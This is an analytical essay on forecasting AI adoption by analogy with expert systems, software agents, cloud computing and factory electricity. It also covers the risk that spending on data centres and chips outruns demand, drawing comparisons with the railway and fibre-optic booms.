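Comparisons with electricity assume that AI will eventually succeed. Earlier kinds of AI mostly didn't deliver what their supporters had promised. Expert systems were the leading commercial AI of the 1980s. A programmer would interview a specialist, such as a loan officer, and turn the answers into a long list of if-then rules. But specialists often couldn't explain how they made a decision, and whenever the law or the product changed, someone had to find the outdated rules and rewrite them without breaking the others. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* links the slump that followed to the difficulty of gathering this knowledge and making it usable.

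Software agents were the next disappointment. In 1996 the researcher Nwana wrote that an information business that didn't invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana and a colleague admitted that expectations had been too high. From 2001, supporters of the Semantic Web tried to help agents by getting people to publish web pages in a form that software could reason about. Website owners had a weak incentive to do this, because they did the extra work while other people's agents got much of the benefit. Research boomed for most of a decade and then faded.

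None of the illustrated histories of AI that *Semantic Web and Software Agents* reviewed mentions either software agents or the Semantic Web. This should worry anyone who forecasts by analogy, because people choose their comparisons from the technologies they remember, such as electricity.

Today's models can read ordinary web pages and policy documents, so nobody has to write thousands of rules or mark up the whole web first. The old failures are therefore a poor guide to whether AI agents can work, but they are still a useful warning about upkeep and forecasts. Someone still has to decide which version of a policy is current, whether the company uses an expert system or a language model. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that business applications would probably "collapse" as agents took over their work, but by 2026 most organisations still hadn't deployed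 any agents.

### What each comparison predicts

On a standard S-curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year, so a forecaster can apply one technology's growth rate to another. About 25% of American businesses used AI in autumn 2026, or one user for every three non-users. The table shows when AI would reach 50% and 80% of businesses at different growth rates.

| AI spreads as fast as | Yearly growth in the ratio of users to non-users | 50% of businesses | 80% of businesses |
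|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing in Europe, 2014 to 2025 | 16% | 2034 | 2043 |
| Electric power in American factories, 1900 to 1929 | 17%, then 15% after half-way | 2033 | 2043 |
| AI itself, November 2025 to October 2026 | 64% | end of 2028 | 2031 |
| Software agents in the 1990s | none that lasted | never | never |

Cloud computing and factory electricity spread at almost the same pace, although they came a century apart and cloud customers didn't have to build anything. The similarity could be a coincidence. AI has recently spread about four times as fast, but that estimate is based on less than a year of data, and early adopters are usually the easiest to win over.

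The measure of adoption matters as much as the choice of comparison. Electricity's figure is its share of all factory power, whereas a business counts as an AI user even if one employee uses AI once a fortnight. A closer match would be the share of working time that involves AI. If that share started at the executives' 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week and grew at electricity's pace, it would reach half of working time in about 2047.

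*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to using earlier waves to predict AI adoption. It argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI like past technologies. The objection is a good one, because a technology that is about to take off and one that will spread slowly for decades can look much the same early on. But the difference soon shows. By autumn 2027, about 28% of American businesses would use AI at cloud computing's pace and 35% at AI's own recent pace, a gap that the Census Bureau's survey is large enough to detect.

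The right comparison also depends on the job. Driverless taxis, which arrived years later than promised, are a sensible guide for AI that could injure someone, while cloud software is a better guide for AI that drafts emails. Electricity is a better guide for any use of AI that requires a company to reorganise. AI's own recent growth is probably the best guide to how many businesses will use it at all over the next year or two. Comparisons with slower technologies are more useful for predicting when those businesses will get much out of it.

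### When investment outruns use

Demand for new infrastructure can also arrive too late for the investors who funded it. In 19th-century Britain, many people, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill, invested in railways before share prices crashed. The railway companies then used the money they had raised to build lines across the country, according to *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. The internet boom ended similarly. The crash of 2000 caused 135 large dotcom companies to fail, but telecoms firms had by then invested billions in the fibre-optic cables that would carry the later internet.

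A cable can keep operating after its owner goes bankrupt. If a cable cost $1 billion and earns $40 million a year after running costs, the return is 4%, which would ruin an owner who had borrowed the money at 8%. If someone else then buys the cable for $300 million, the same $40 million is a return of about 13%. The new owner has good reason to keep it running and can afford to charge customers less.

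The cable also has to last until the customers arrive. If demand takes six years to catch up, a cable that lasts 30 years has 24 left, while an AI chip that lasts five years has none. A chip can become worthless even if it still works. If an old chip uses $1 of electricity to do a job that a new chip can do for 60 cents, including the cost of buying the new chip, the old one isn't worth running. But engineers can often keep an old cable competitive by replacing the equipment at its ends.

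Falling prices make this worse for the owners of chips. Centre for Future Generations quotes Dane Vahey of OpenAI as saying that the price of using AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. At the lower price, an owner's chips have to do 100 times as much work to earn the same revenue. More efficient software probably accounts for part of the fall, and it also lets old chips do more work, which would offset some of their owners' losses.

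Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* names outdated data-centre spending as the most notable risk, but predicts that adoption will continue without delay. Sequoia invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in that prediction. It may still be right, because most companies lack usable records and trained staff rather than chips. But a crash could raise their costs if AI providers that now lose money had to charge enough to cover their spending.

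AI chips are therefore a poor match for the railways, whose creditors still had track that trains could use. The rest of a data centre is a better match. Buildings, cooling systems and grid connections can outlast several generations of chips, and a new owner could buy them cheaply and install newer chips. If chips account for $60 of every $100 spent on a data centre, only the other $40 will have paid for something useful to a buyer six years later.
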